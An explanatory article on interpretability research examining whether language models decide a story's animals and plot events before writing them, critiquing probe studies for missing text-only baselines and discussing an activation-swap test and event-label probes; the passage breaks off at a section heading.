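# How early language models settle the characters and endings of their stories

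## What it means for a story element to be settled before it is written

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write stories one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The model reads the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A small program picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. This process doesn't require an outline, and the model doesn't have to produce any of the ending until the last few steps. Still, the stories are mostly coherent, and researchers can predict some things about them from the numbers inside the model before the words appear. How early a model settles a story's characters and ending depends a good deal on what "settle" means.

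### Layers, activations and probes

A language model processes text through a stack of layers to produce probabilities for the next token. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied four models with 40 to 64 layers. Each layer computes a vector, usually thousands of numbers long, for each token position. This vector is called the activation (or hidden state) and is written $h_t^{\ell}$ for position $t$ and layer $\ell$. It depends only on the tokens up to position $t$. The last layer's activation at the final position gives the probabilities for the next token. Later steps can also use activations from earlier positions through attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions.

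The prefix is the prompt plus any of the story written so far. The activation at the last token of the prompt is especially important here because the model computes it before writing the story's first word.

There are two common ways to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. Sampling draws one at random according to the model's probabilities, which is why the same request to a chatbot usually gets a different answer the second time.

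A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes

$$\hat{y} = g(W h_{\ell} + b),$$

where $h_{\ell}$ is an activation at layer $\ell$, $W$ and $b$ are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and $g$ turns the result into a prediction. Some researchers put one or more nonlinear layers in place of $W$, which lets the probe find more tangled patterns. To build a probe for stories, one has a model write many of them, saves the activation at a chosen point in each, labels each story with what it later turned out to contain, and fits the probe on part of the collection. If the probe then beats some stated baseline on stories held back from the fitting, the property is decodable at that point. The choice of baseline matters more than it may seem.

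### Fixation, decodability and causal role

Let $A$ be some element of a story, such as the animal that appears in it, and let $x$ be a prefix. The model's next-token probabilities imply a probability for every complete continuation $y$, namely the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Adding up the continuations in which the element takes the value $a$ gives

$$p(A = a \mid x) = \sum_{y\,:\,A(y) = a} p(y \mid x).$$

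A real story has far too many possible continuations to compute this sum, but one can estimate it by having the model finish the same prefix many times and counting the results. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of estimate to track how the odds of different outcomes shift from token to token. Its example is a story that opens with Billy waking up in either a hotel or a spaceship. Changing that one word gives a very different distribution over what happens next.

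The entropy of the element measures how open it still is:

$$H(A \mid x) = -\sum_a p(a \mid x)\,\log_2 p(a \mid x).$$

The unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when one value is certain, 1 bit when two values are equally likely, and 2 bits when four are. (Textbooks often write $H(A \mid X)$, with a capital $X$, for the average of this quantity over many prefixes.)

Fixation means that one value of a story element has nearly all the probability given the prefix. If an owl has probability 0.99 and a rabbit 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, and for most purposes the animal is fixed. This is a claim about the model's behaviour, and one could establish it without looking at activations.

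A story element can be decodable from a model's activations without being fixed, because a probe can beat its baseline even when the outcomes it predicts are only somewhat more likely than the alternatives. A fixed element may also fail to be decodable if it depends on the prefix in a way too complicated for the probe to capture.

Neither of these shows that the model uses the information to write. Suppose a probe at the end of a prompt about a forest predicts an owl. The activation very likely carries information about the forest, and if forests mostly bring owls in this model's stories, the probe can learn to turn "forest" into "owl" by itself. When the model later writes "owl", it may be drawing on the word "forest" through attention, without using whatever the probe detected. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that activations can hold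 leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. *Where's the Plan?* (2026), which uses probes to predict the rhyme of a coming line of verse from the line break before it, likewise warns that information about the rhyme could accumulate there without being used.

This limit on probes has long been known. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, explains that a probe can reveal a correlation between activations and a property without showing that the model uses the property in its predictions. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which interventions must then confirm. In an intervention, researchers change the activation and check whether the story changes with it. Only such evidence can show forward planning, in which an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write it, or backward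 planning, in which the representation also shapes the words leading up to it.

The literature does not always keep these claims apart. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) trains probes to predict, among other things, which animal a short story will feature. It concludes from non-trivial predictions that the model plans its response, and leaves the question of cause to future work. *Parascopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) also defines planning as decodability before the text exists. It acknowledges that a powerful enough probe might infer a plan that is not there, from correlations alone, and that a failed probe does not prove that there is no plan. This is fine as a working definition, but a reader who sees the word "plans" in an abstract will probably assume that the decoded information has a causal role, and often the evidence shows only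 that it can be decoded.

### Greedy decoding: one prompt, one story

Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines the first token, the prompt and the first token determine the second, and so on to the end. Every element of the story therefore has probability 1 or 0 before the model has written anything, and $H(A \mid x) = 0$. Fixation is trivial in this case because it holds for every element, including the murderer's name on the last page of a novel, even if the model computes nothing about the ending until it gets there.

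The prompt therefore contains all the information needed to predict the story, because someone with the prompt, the model and enough time could find out by running the model. So does the activation at the end of the prompt. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard models of this kind, two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. They also compared activations across a large set of prompts in six models and found no two alike. So the activation identifies the prompt and therefore the greedy story. The activation cannot contain more information about the story than the prompt does, because processing can lose information but never add any. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applies this principle, the data-processing inequality, to probes. *A Bayesian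 Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) concludes that, under mild conditions, a model's internal representations hold exactly as much information about any task as the original sentence.

If the information is all there from the start, what does a successful probe tell us? It tells us that the information has become easy to read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this precise. They ask how well one can predict an outcome $Y$ from $X$ using only predictors from some limited family $\mathcal{V}$, for example all linear probes. Write $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ for the smallest average surprise (negative log-probability of the true outcome) that any predictor in the family can achieve when it sees $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ for the smallest it can achieve without $X$. The usable information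 is the difference:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

An intercepted message in cipher, for example, may contain the enemy's plans. Someone with unlimited computation could extract them, but the message is almost useless to an ordinary reader. Decrypting it adds no information in the classical sense, but it adds a great deal of usable information.

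With greedy decoding, a prompt determines its story roughly as a cipher determines its plain text, and the model does the decrypting. Suppose a linear probe fails to predict the story's outcome from the raw words of the prompt or from the activations of layer 5, but succeeds at layer 30. Then the layers in between have done some of the computation that leads from the prompt to the outcome, well before the outcome appears in the text. That would be an interesting finding, but it would depend on the family of probes used, since a stronger probe might have succeeded at layer 5 by doing that computation itself.

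With greedy decoding, the prompt determines the story provided the arithmetic stays the same, but on real computers the arithmetic can vary slightly. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a post on the blog of the AI company Thinking Machines, Horace He gave a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The differences came from rounding. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers up. This slightly changes the results, which occasionally changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. When he kept the order of the additions the same, all 1,000 texts were identical.

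A more important reservation about greedy decoding is that the greedy story need not be typical. Dong and colleagues describe it as reflecting the model's most probable output, and it often does, but greedy decoding only picks the most probable token at each step. For example, after some prompt, the word "Deep" might have probability 0.4 and lead to an owl, while "Once" and "One" each have probability 0.3 and lead to a rabbit. The greedy story would then always have an owl, even though sampled stories would have a rabbit 60% of the time.

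### Sampling: one prompt, many stories

With sampling, $p(A \mid x)$ can take any value between 0 and 1, so whether $A$ is fixed is no longer a trivial question. Probes raise a different difficulty.

If we sample 500 stories from one fixed prompt, the model computes the prompt-end activation before the first random draw, so the activation is the same for all 500. A probe applied to it therefore gives the same answer every time. The probe is most accurate when that answer is the most common outcome, and its accuracy then equals the probability of that outcome, $\max_a p(a \mid x)$. A better probe or a larger model would not help, because the stories differ only through later random draws, and the activation contains no information about those draws.

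(Rounding does make the vectors differ a little from run to run, but hardly enough to matter. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, varied batch size and numerical precision for three models and found that only 0.076% of probe verdicts at the end of the prompt changed.)

Jung and colleagues worked in this setting. They gave each model the single prompt "Write a long story", sampled 500 stories per model, and left the last position of the prompt out of all their reported tests. Their probes read activations at later points, after the stories had diverged.

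The activation at the end of a prompt can carry the odds of a story element. A probe trained on many prompts could in principle learn that one prompt gives an owl 70% of the time and another 20%. Dong and colleagues, who took all their labels from greedy decoding, suggest training probes on such distributions, or on averages over perhaps ten samples per prompt, but they leave this for later work. There is some evidence that activations represent more than one possibility at once. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find a path through a graph that had two correct paths and one decoy, none of which shared nodes. In the cases the model solved, they measured how much its activations before the answer had in common with the correct path it did not take. The figure was about 7.6 times that for the decoy on short paths and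 about 1.45 times on longer ones. This result may not apply to stories, since a plot differs from a path through a graph.

### Owls, frogs and a coin toss

Suppose a researcher has a model write short stories from a large set of prompts. Half the prompts describe a forest, and their stories contain an owl with probability 0.9 and a rabbit with probability 0.1. The other half describe a pond, and their stories contain a frog with probability 0.9 and a duck with probability 0.1.

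Given either kind of prompt, the entropy of the animal is

$$H(A \mid x) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47 \text{ bits}.$$

For someone who does not know the prompt, the four animals have probabilities 0.45, 0.05, 0.45 and 0.05, and the entropy is about 1.47 bits. That is exactly 1 bit more than for someone who knows the prompt, and the extra bit is the information in the answer to "forest or pond?".

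A probe on the activation at the end of the prompt can score 90% by predicting "owl" for forests and "frog" for ponds. Always guessing "owl" scores only 45%, but beating that baseline does not show that the model has settled on an animal in advance, because anyone who has read the prompt and a few of the model's earlier stories could also score 90%. The probe gets every rabbit and duck wrong, and those are the only stories in which a correct prediction would have shown something that the prompt does not give away.

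If a single prompt replaces all these prompts, and the model follows it with a story about an owl half the time and a rabbit half the time, the entropy is 1 bit with or without the prompt. No probe at the end of the prompt predicts the animal with more than 50% accuracy, except by luck in a small test set.

Greedy decoding changes the numbers again. Suppose it produces an owl for every forest and a frog for every pond. The rare animals then disappear from the data and the probe's score rises to 100%, although the model and its probabilities have not changed.

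| Set-up | Entropy, prompt unknown | Entropy given the prompt | Best score without the prompt | Best score from the prompt or its activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest and pond prompts, sampling | 1.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 45% | 90% |
| Forest and pond prompts, greedy decoding | 1 bit | 0 bits | 50% | 100% |
| One prompt, even split, sampling | 1 bit | 1 bit | 50% | 50% |

Probes may still do more than repeat the prompt. In real data the clues are subtler than "forest", and activations may make usable some information that a simple reader of the text would miss. Researchers can test this by comparing the probe with a text-only baseline, a predictor that sees the visible text but not the activations of the model that wrote the story. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of diverging response modes, reports a related check. It used a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model to predict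 which prompts would make that model's responses derail. The probe reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 0.87. An identical probe on a 1-billion-parameter model, which had never produced any of the responses, reached 0.72, because the troublesome prompts were more ambiguous to begin with. Some of the remaining difference of about 15 points may come from the larger model extracting more detail from the same prompt.

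Once the story is under way, a probe must still be compared with a predictor given only the words. If the forest story continues with a small brown shape hopping through the leaves, the probability of an owl might fall from 0.9 to 0.5, and the entropy would rise from 0.47 bits to 1. Averaged over everything the model might write next, entropy can only fall or stay level, but along a single story it can rise. If a pair of long ears then appears, the rabbit is almost certain. A probe at that point will easily predict the rabbit, but so will the predictor given only the words. The probe's success is evidence about the inside of the model only to the extent that it does better.

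## Predicting which animal will appear

The best-known evidence that a language model settles on a character in advance comes from Dong and colleagues. They trained probes to predict which animal will appear in a coming story, along with five properties of responses unrelated to fiction: the response's length, the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem, the option chosen in a multiple-choice question, whether that option would be correct, and whether the model would be right about a factual claim.

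The story experiment is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The main text describes the task as writing a story that features an animal, and the first figure of the published version illustrates it with a fox leaving a spaceship. The prompt in the appendix supplies the first sentence of an existing story and adds: "Continue this story with one sentence that introduces a new animal character." The model writes only that sentence. The animal need not matter to the plot, and the story never reaches an ending.

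### One sentence, four animals

The opening sentences came from TinyStories and ROCStories, two collections of very short stories. TinyStories uses words simple enough for small children, and ROCStories describes everyday events. For example, a model continued the opening "Once upon a time, there was a big car named Dependable" with "As Dependable was cruising down the highway, a chatty parrot".

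Dong and colleagues tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (from the Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2 families) and the four base models they were built from. Base models have only learned to continue text and do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers showed them four worked examples before each opening. In one example, a lonely girl on her front steps gets a puppy, and in another, twins hiking through the woods come across a squirrel.

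The models generated all the responses with greedy decoding. Dong and colleagues discarded responses with no animal, with several animals, or with an animal in the first two words, and any shorter than 8 tokens. For each model, they selected the four animals it produced most often and kept equal numbers of responses for each, so random guessing scores 25%.

This filtering gives clean data, but it probably makes the task easier. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) repeated the experiment in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* with 1,000 TinyStories openings, and typically had about 600 left after keeping only the four most common animals. Many of the discarded openings presumably involved rarer animals. These animals matter for the same reason as the rabbits and ducks in the forest and pond example. The four animals can also differ between models, so two models' scores may not measure performance on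 the same task.

Dong and colleagues enlarged the data by cutting some responses off at a random point several tokens before the animal. They ran the model on the prompt plus the fragment and saved the activation at the cut. Each fragment went into the same part of the data as the response it came from, so no probe trained on a piece of a test response. But this rule implies that the test set also contains fragments, in which case the scores mix predictions from the bare prompt with predictions from a partly written sentence. The animal may be easier to guess from a fragment. For example, one opening in the paper says only that a girl named Mia went for a walk, while the continuation, which begins "As she strolled through the park", also tells the reader where she is.

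### The probes

Each probe has one hidden layer between the activation and the prediction:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h_\ell + b_1) + b_2\big).$$

The matrix $W_1$ turns the activation $h_\ell$ into a shorter list of numbers, whose length is the probe's width, and ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zero. $W_2$ turns the result into four scores, one per animal, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Dong and colleagues tried eleven widths, doubling from 1 to 1,024, at every layer of each model. They trained the probes on 60% of the data for 400 passes, kept 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

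A model with 32 layers gives 352 combinations of layer and width, and the paper reports the test score of the best one. The best combination is usually chosen on validation data, but the paper doesn't state explicitly that it was. Choosing it on the test data would inflate the scores through luck, though probably not by enough to matter. If the test set had 120 stories, a fifth of 600, the score of a probe that guesses at random would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points, and the best of 352 such probes would score around 37%. The scores in Hanna and Ameisen's replication are much higher than that.

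### How well the probes did

The paper measures success by the F1 score. For one animal, this combines precision $P$ (the share of "owl" predictions that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of actual owls that the probe finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The overall score is the average of the four animals' scores. Dong and colleagues say that because the classes are balanced, F1 and accuracy are about the same.

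Probes for all eight models did clearly better than random guessing. Hanna and Ameisen replicated the experiment using the same prompt, greedy decoding and probes of width 64. They took activations only from the last token of the prompt, which avoids the problem with fragments. For the chat version of Llama-3-8B, the only model in both studies, they got F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 and judged this similar to the original result.

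In terms of information, that is a modest amount. Four equally common animals have an entropy of 2 bits. If a probe's answer $\hat{A}$ is right 65% of the time, Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain for someone who knows the answer:

$$H(A \mid \hat{A}) \le h(0.35) + 0.35 \log_2 3 \approx 1.49 \text{ bits},$$

where $h(0.35)$ is the entropy of an event with probability 0.35. The probe therefore supplies at least 0.51 bits, and exactly that if its errors fall evenly on the other three animals. In the forest and pond example, the setting alone supplied a full bit.

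Probes trained on story openings from one of the two collections, TinyStories and ROCStories, also beat chance on the other, so they had not just learned the quirks of one collection. Widening the probes stopped helping at a width of about 32, compared with about 16 for predicting response length and 8 for predicting whether an answer is correct. Dong and colleagues take this to mean that predicting the animal requires a more sophisticated probe.

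Their probes did best in the later layers, with scores rising suddenly in some models and gradually in others. They argue that this build-up points to learned computation rather than simple statistical correlations. It would be the right kind of evidence under the theory of usable information, since it would show the model making the animal easier to read as it processes the prompt. The replication did not find this build-up in Llama-3-8B, where the score was already 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. A couple of layers could plausibly gather a few telling words from the opening at the end of the prompt, but it would be more surprising if they could work out a sentence that the model hasn't started writing.

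### Larger models

Dong and colleagues also compared ten chat models from four families, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Within each family, the probes did better on larger models, but size did not predict the score across families. For animals, the line they fit to the overall trend has a shallow slope of 0.019. If that is the gain in F1 per doubling of size, F1 rises by only about 0.1 over the whole range. It can't be the gain per billion parameters, since F1 would then exceed 1.

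Hanna and Ameisen's results are less regular. In the Qwen3 family, the models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters had F1 scores near 0.6, while the others, including the 14-billion-parameter model, scored below 0.5.

Even a steady rise in probe accuracy with model size could have an explanation other than planning. A small model might bring in a dog or a bird largely regardless of the opening, while a larger one might match the animal to the scene. Both the opening and a probe would then predict the larger model's animal better, even if that model planned no further ahead.

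### Accuracy between the prompt and the animal

Dong and colleagues applied their probes at seven evenly spaced points between the start of the response and the token before the animal. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the model starts with an overview of the response, then focuses on the next few words, and returns to a clear plan as the context builds up.

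The rise at the end doesn't require a plan, since by then the text may say "a chatty", from which a reader could also guess the parrot. The dip may come from the training data, which was taken from the end of the prompt and from cuts several tokens before the animal. If most of the cuts were close to the animal, the probes had the least training data from the middle of the sentence. Activations there also have to help predict the next word, which may have nothing to do with animals.

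A real dip would not mean that the model had lost the choice either, because it could have stored an animal at the end of the prompt and retrieved it later through attention, without copying it forward at every token. Dong and colleagues could test the simplest explanation by training a separate probe for each of the seven points and comparing each probe with a predictor that sees the same words.

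### What the opening sentence gives away

The only baseline in Dong and colleagues' paper is random guessing. The experiment's main weakness is that they describe no text-only baseline, because the opening sentence may itself suggest the animal. Their worked examples include such natural associations as the woods with a squirrel and loneliness with a puppy.

A simple classifier fitted to the word counts of each opening would serve as a text-only baseline. If it predicted the animal as well as the probe, the activations would have added nothing. If it did much worse, that would suggest the model had computed something beyond the word counts, though a stronger text-only classifier might still match the probe. Other researchers have since made such comparisons for plot events.

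Such baselines have often done surprisingly well in neighbouring areas. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) used probes to predict which items a language model would fail on. The probes scored between 0.58 and 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. Predictions based on the average failure rate of five other models on the same item scored between 0.86 and 0.93, even though those models could contain no information about the first model's inner state. The probes were probably detecting mostly how hard each item was. The paper concludes that the probes are useful in practice, because they need no other models, but are not evidence of self-knowledge.

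The same check would be easy to run for animals by having several other models continue each opening and predicting the animal most of them chose. If this worked as well as the probe, the opening and the tendencies that language models share would largely determine the animal.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared probes of a model's activations with predictors based on features of the prompt, such as the category of a question. The probes were at most about 3 percentage points better than the best of these predictors at predicting whether an answer would be correct, a difference within the noise. The paper also gives a reason why probes might do better at predicting the animal. Whether an answer is correct depends on the world, and the model does not have to represent it. But the model itself determines whether it refuses a question, so its late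 activations must encode that choice at some point. The model also chooses the animal, but it only has to do so by the time it writes the word, and the dispute is over whether it does so earlier.

A probe that succeeds on a second collection of stories may still be relying on an association found in both collections. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of a model's visible answer predicted correctness at least as well as probes did, and that faulty labels could create a spurious probe signal that persisted on new data. Transfer between TinyStories and ROCStories rules out patterns peculiar to one of them, but not the link between ponds and frogs, which presumably holds in both.

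The animal is also predicted only a short way ahead. In the example about the car, nine words come before the parrot. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, used linear probes at the end of a prompt to predict which option Llama-3.1-8B would choose after first writing an explanation. Their probes beat chance on all eight sets of multiple-choice questions and matched the model's eventual answer 88% of the time on one of them. Accuracy was slightly worse for longer outputs. This extends the basic finding beyond a single sentence, but a question determines its answer more than an opening sentence determines the end of a story. Predicting the parrot is therefore weak evidence that a probe could predict a murderer 5,000 words ahead.

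### First-token shortcuts

Dong and colleagues address one way in which a probe could succeed without any planning. Suppose a prompt asks for a yes-or-no answer in either English or French. At the start of the response, a probe could predict whether the answer will come from "yes" and "no" or from "oui" and "non" by detecting the language of the first token. They call this a first-token shortcut, and to exclude it they count something as planning only if the activation encodes a later property that one could not infer from the next token.

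The researchers designed both tasks so that the answer doesn't come at the very start of the response. In the multiple-choice task, the model has to explain its reasoning before it names an option. In the story task, they drop any response with an animal in its first two words, so that a probe can't succeed just by anticipating a sentence that starts with "A rabbit".

This defence works against the most direct version of the problem, but it doesn't show that the first token and the animal are independent. A model might tend to start with "Suddenly" when a dog is coming and with "As" when a bird is. Trying to predict the animal from the first token alone could test this.

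Blocking first-token shortcuts also leaves the prompt unchanged. In the French example, the probe hardly needs the first token, because the request already specifies the language. Likewise, if an opening mentions a pond, that clue is available before the model has computed a next token, and moving the frog to the end of the sentence doesn't remove it. Blocking these shortcuts therefore shows that the probe predicts something beyond the next word, but the prediction may still come from the prompt.

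### Control tasks

Another concern is that the probes are flexible enough to memorise their training data completely. An activation in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so a probe of width 64 has more than 260,000 weights, and in the replication it learned them from roughly 360 stories. Testing on held-out stories guards against simple memorisation, but the probe may still work out much of the prediction itself, rather than reading a choice the model has already made.

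The usual check is a control task, an idea that *Knowing Without Naming* credits to Hewitt and Liang (2019). Researchers replace the real labels with arbitrary ones and train the same kind of probe again. The difference is called selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on real labels} - \text{accuracy on arbitrary labels}.$$

A probe that does equally well on both has shown only that it can learn almost anything.

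The way arbitrary labels are assigned makes a big difference. *Knowing Without Naming* shuffled its labels and got a score of about 0.51, close to chance. This is evidence against errors such as test items leaking into the training data. But the same probes did worse than the average of five other models, so passing the shuffled-label test is little evidence of where a probe's information comes from.

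Shuffling would be even less informative for the animals. If every opening gets a random animal, no probe can predict the labels of openings it hasn't seen, so any probe will score about 25%. A better control would tie the arbitrary labels to something that recurs. Names such as Lily, Ben and Mia recur in these stories, so one could assign Lily an owl and Ben a frog every time, and test whether the probe learns the rule from activations. If it did so nearly as well as it learned the real animals, then it could look up an animal from a detail of the prompt that has no bearing on what the model will write, and the real result would be much less impressive. Dong and colleagues report no control task. They find that a width of 32 is enough, which is somewhat reassuring, but a probe of that width still has about 131,000 weights for Llama-3-8B.

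### Asking the model instead

Dong and colleagues also compared the probes with the models' own predictions. In separate runs, they asked each model to predict the length of its response or the animal that would appear in it, and checked the prediction against the greedy response. Base models did about as well as chance or worse. Chat models were only slightly better, and far less accurate than the probes. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models encode more about their plans than they can explicitly access.

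The comparison favours the probes, which train on many examples of the chat model's behaviour and then pick from four animals. The chat model gets no such training, and it has to forecast its continuation of one prompt while responding to another. Fine-tuning it on the same examples before asking for forecasts would be fairer. A text-only baseline would also help, since if simple word counts also beat the model's forecasts, the probes' advantage would mostly reflect the value of having seen the model's past choices.

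Probes also outperform a model's own answers in tasks that involve no planning. *Structured but Silent* (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B classify queries on three scales by the capabilities they require. Probes got all three labels right 94% of the time, while the model, given four examples, did so 68% of the time. In 29.6% of cases the probe was fully right and the model wasn't, and the reverse happened in 3.6%. These labels describe the query, not a future response. A probe can therefore do much better than a model's stated answer just because it has learned the researchers' categories more thoroughly.

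Still, activations can contain more information than a model's output shows. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* tested this with a puzzle in which an ant follows a series of moves on a grid and the model judges a statement about where it ends up. A predictor that saw only the statements scored exactly 0.500, so they contained no clues to the answer. On short paths, a probe scored 0.70 and a measure based on the model's output scored 0.59. On paths too long for the model to follow silently, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, which the paper treats as essentially no hidden knowledge. The gap on short paths is real but fairly small, and it was measurable only because the visible text had no clues in it, whereas story openings have many.

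### Swapping the last activation

In an appendix to their paper, Hanna and Ameisen tested directly whether the model uses what the probe finds. They paired each prompt with a random one that had led to a different animal. For example, the first might lead to a fox and the second to a bird. While the model continued the fox prompt, they replaced its last-token activations at every layer with those from the bird prompt.

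The swap guarantees that the first new token is the one the bird prompt would have produced. After that, the model can still attend to the rest of the fox prompt, but anything it takes from the last position comes from the bird prompt. If the activation that the probe reads determines the animal, a bird should appear.

For every model tested, the other prompt's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the animal changed at all in fewer than 30%. Even these changes may not have been meaningful. If 30% of the animals changed, and each was equally likely to become any of the other three, the other prompt's animal would appear 10% of the time by chance.

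Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the features found by the probes are not highly relevant causally, and they think it unlikely that the models plan in this task. They note, however, that the swap worked better in Llama-3-8B, the only one of Dong and colleagues' models they tested, than in the Qwen3 models. They also note that if several features determine the animal, one would have to find and change all of them to get a strong effect. A model could, for example, record its choice at several positions in the prompt, and replacing one of these records might then have little effect. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out an early choice, but it is strong evidence that the activation at the end of the prompt, where the probes succeed, doesn't determine the animal. The simpler explanation is that the model gets the animal from the words of the opening when it has to name one, and the swap didn't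 change those words.

On one point the result supports Dong and colleagues. The first token came from the other prompt and the animal usually stayed the same, so the first token doesn't seem to settle the animal. (Many of these sentences may start with the same word, such as "As", which would weaken this evidence.)

Hanna and Ameisen also looked for signs of backward planning, in which the choice of animal shapes the words before it, but found the continuations generic. In their example, Mia and her father are polishing their car when "a small, curious fox darted into the garage". Plenty of animals are small and curious, so nothing before "fox" seems to prepare for a fox in particular. Dong and colleagues' example is less generic, since "chatty" suits a parrot better than it suits most animals. The model may have had the parrot in its activations and written an adjective to fit. Or it may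 have written "chatty" first, because talking animals are common in children's stories, and then a parrot as the obvious match. Both produce the same sentence, so telling them apart would require changing the model's representation of the parrot before it writes "chatty" and seeing whether the adjective changes too.

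## Predicting what kind of event comes next

Predicting that a fox will appear in the next sentence falls far short of predicting a plot. Jung and colleagues came closest to probing for plot in October 2026, when they tested whether activations predict the events of whole stories. Unlike the animal study, theirs compares the probes with predictors that use only the text. The probes predict what kind of change a coming event will bring, not the particular event, and the kinds are very broad.

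### From stories to labelled events

Four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters (OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral) each wrote 500 stories. Jung and colleagues accepted only stories that ended on their own after 500 to 4,000 tokens, and had to replace just ten attempts. OLMo's stories average about 1,200 tokens, or perhaps 900 words.

Training a probe requires outcomes that recur across stories, but the 2,000 stories share few plot details. The researchers therefore had a language model, GPT-6 Sol, read each finished story and reduce it to a sequence of main events. A main event is a passage that changes the situation in a way that matters to the story. They told GPT-6 Sol to leave out description, minor actions and intermediate steps, and to treat closely linked changes as one event. After choosing the events, it labeled each one by where the change happens.

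An internal event changes something within a character, such as what they know, feel or intend. For example, a ferryman realises that his regular passenger is the daughter he gave up. A social event changes a relationship or someone's place in a group, as when two rival bakers agree to share a shop. A world-state event changes the outside world, including people's bodies and possessions, as when a flood washes away the village bridge. One event can have several labels. If a widow finds out that her neighbour has been stealing from her and breaks with him, the event is both internal and social.

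This produced 23,355 events, ranging from about 9 per story for OLMo to more than 13 for Qwen and Gemma. About 58% of the events are labelled world-state, 55% internal and 26% social, and 36% have more than one label. A typical event is around 30 words long, and the gap before the next one averages 344 characters, or roughly 60 words.

Each event has at least one of three labels, which allows seven combinations, so even a perfect prediction would supply at most $\log_2 7 \approx 2.8$ bits about the event. A betrayal and a reconciliation are both social events, so a probe could predict every label in a love story correctly without indicating whether the lovers end up together.

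### Do people agree with the labels?

Three people checked GPT-6 Sol's annotation of 30 of OLMo's stories. They judged 270 passages that it had marked as main events and 138 that it had not, without knowing which were which. A majority accepted as main events 91.9% of the marked passages, 4.9% of the unmarked passages that contained only description or background, and 28.6% of the unmarked passages that contained minor actions or changes. GPT-6 Sol therefore seems to miss some events that people would count, although the three people didn't fully agree on what counts as a main event either (their kappa was 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

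Jung and colleagues compared labels on the 175 marked events that all three people had accepted. GPT-6 Sol's average agreement with a single person was 0.59 for internal events, 0.69 for social events and 0.71 for world-state events, compared with 0.58, 0.55 and 0.59 between people. By this measure, GPT-6 Sol labels events about as consistently as a person does, at least for the clearest events in OLMo's stories.

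The boundaries of events are less stable. When GPT-6 Sol annotated 30 stories three times, the exact passages it chose in different runs matched with an F1 of only 0.71, or 0.84 if large overlaps count as matches. One extra or missing event also changes the numbering of every later event, so "four events ahead" is a rough measure. These errors probably lower the scores of all the predictors, and there is no obvious reason they would favour activations over text.

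### Probes at the ends of events

While each model was writing, the researchers saved its activations at the ends of sentences. They then used the activations from the ends of events to predict the labels of later events. The horizon $h$ counts forward from the event that just ended, so at the end of the third event, $h = 1$ means the fourth event and $h = 4$ means the seventh. The test excludes points with fewer than $h$ events remaining.

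The probes are linear and give the probability of a label, with a separate probe for each label, horizon and layer. For each model, Jung and colleagues trained the probes on 300 stories, used 100 to choose the settings and tested on the remaining 100, with each story kept in one group. They chose a single layer per model before looking at test results: layer 22 of 64 for OLMo, 20 of 64 for Qwen, 36 of 60 for Gemma and 21 of 40 for Mistral. This kept them from selecting a probe, out of several hundred, that scored well on the test stories by chance.

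Accuracy would be a poor measure here, since a probe that never predicts a social event would be right about three-quarters of the time. Jung and colleagues used average precision instead. To compute it for social events, one ranks all the test points by the probe's predicted probability and goes down the list. At each position $k$, precision $P_k$ is the share of points so far that really do lead to a social event, and recall $R_k$ is the share of all such points found so far. Then

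$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_k (R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k.$$

Suppose a predictor ranks four points, and the ones it ranks first and third lead to social events. Precision is 1 at the first point and 2/3 at the third, so average precision is their mean, about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1. A predictor that gives every point the same probability scores the base rate, the share of points that lead to a social event. The researchers averaged the scores for the three labels and gave every story equal weight.

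### How far ahead the probes work

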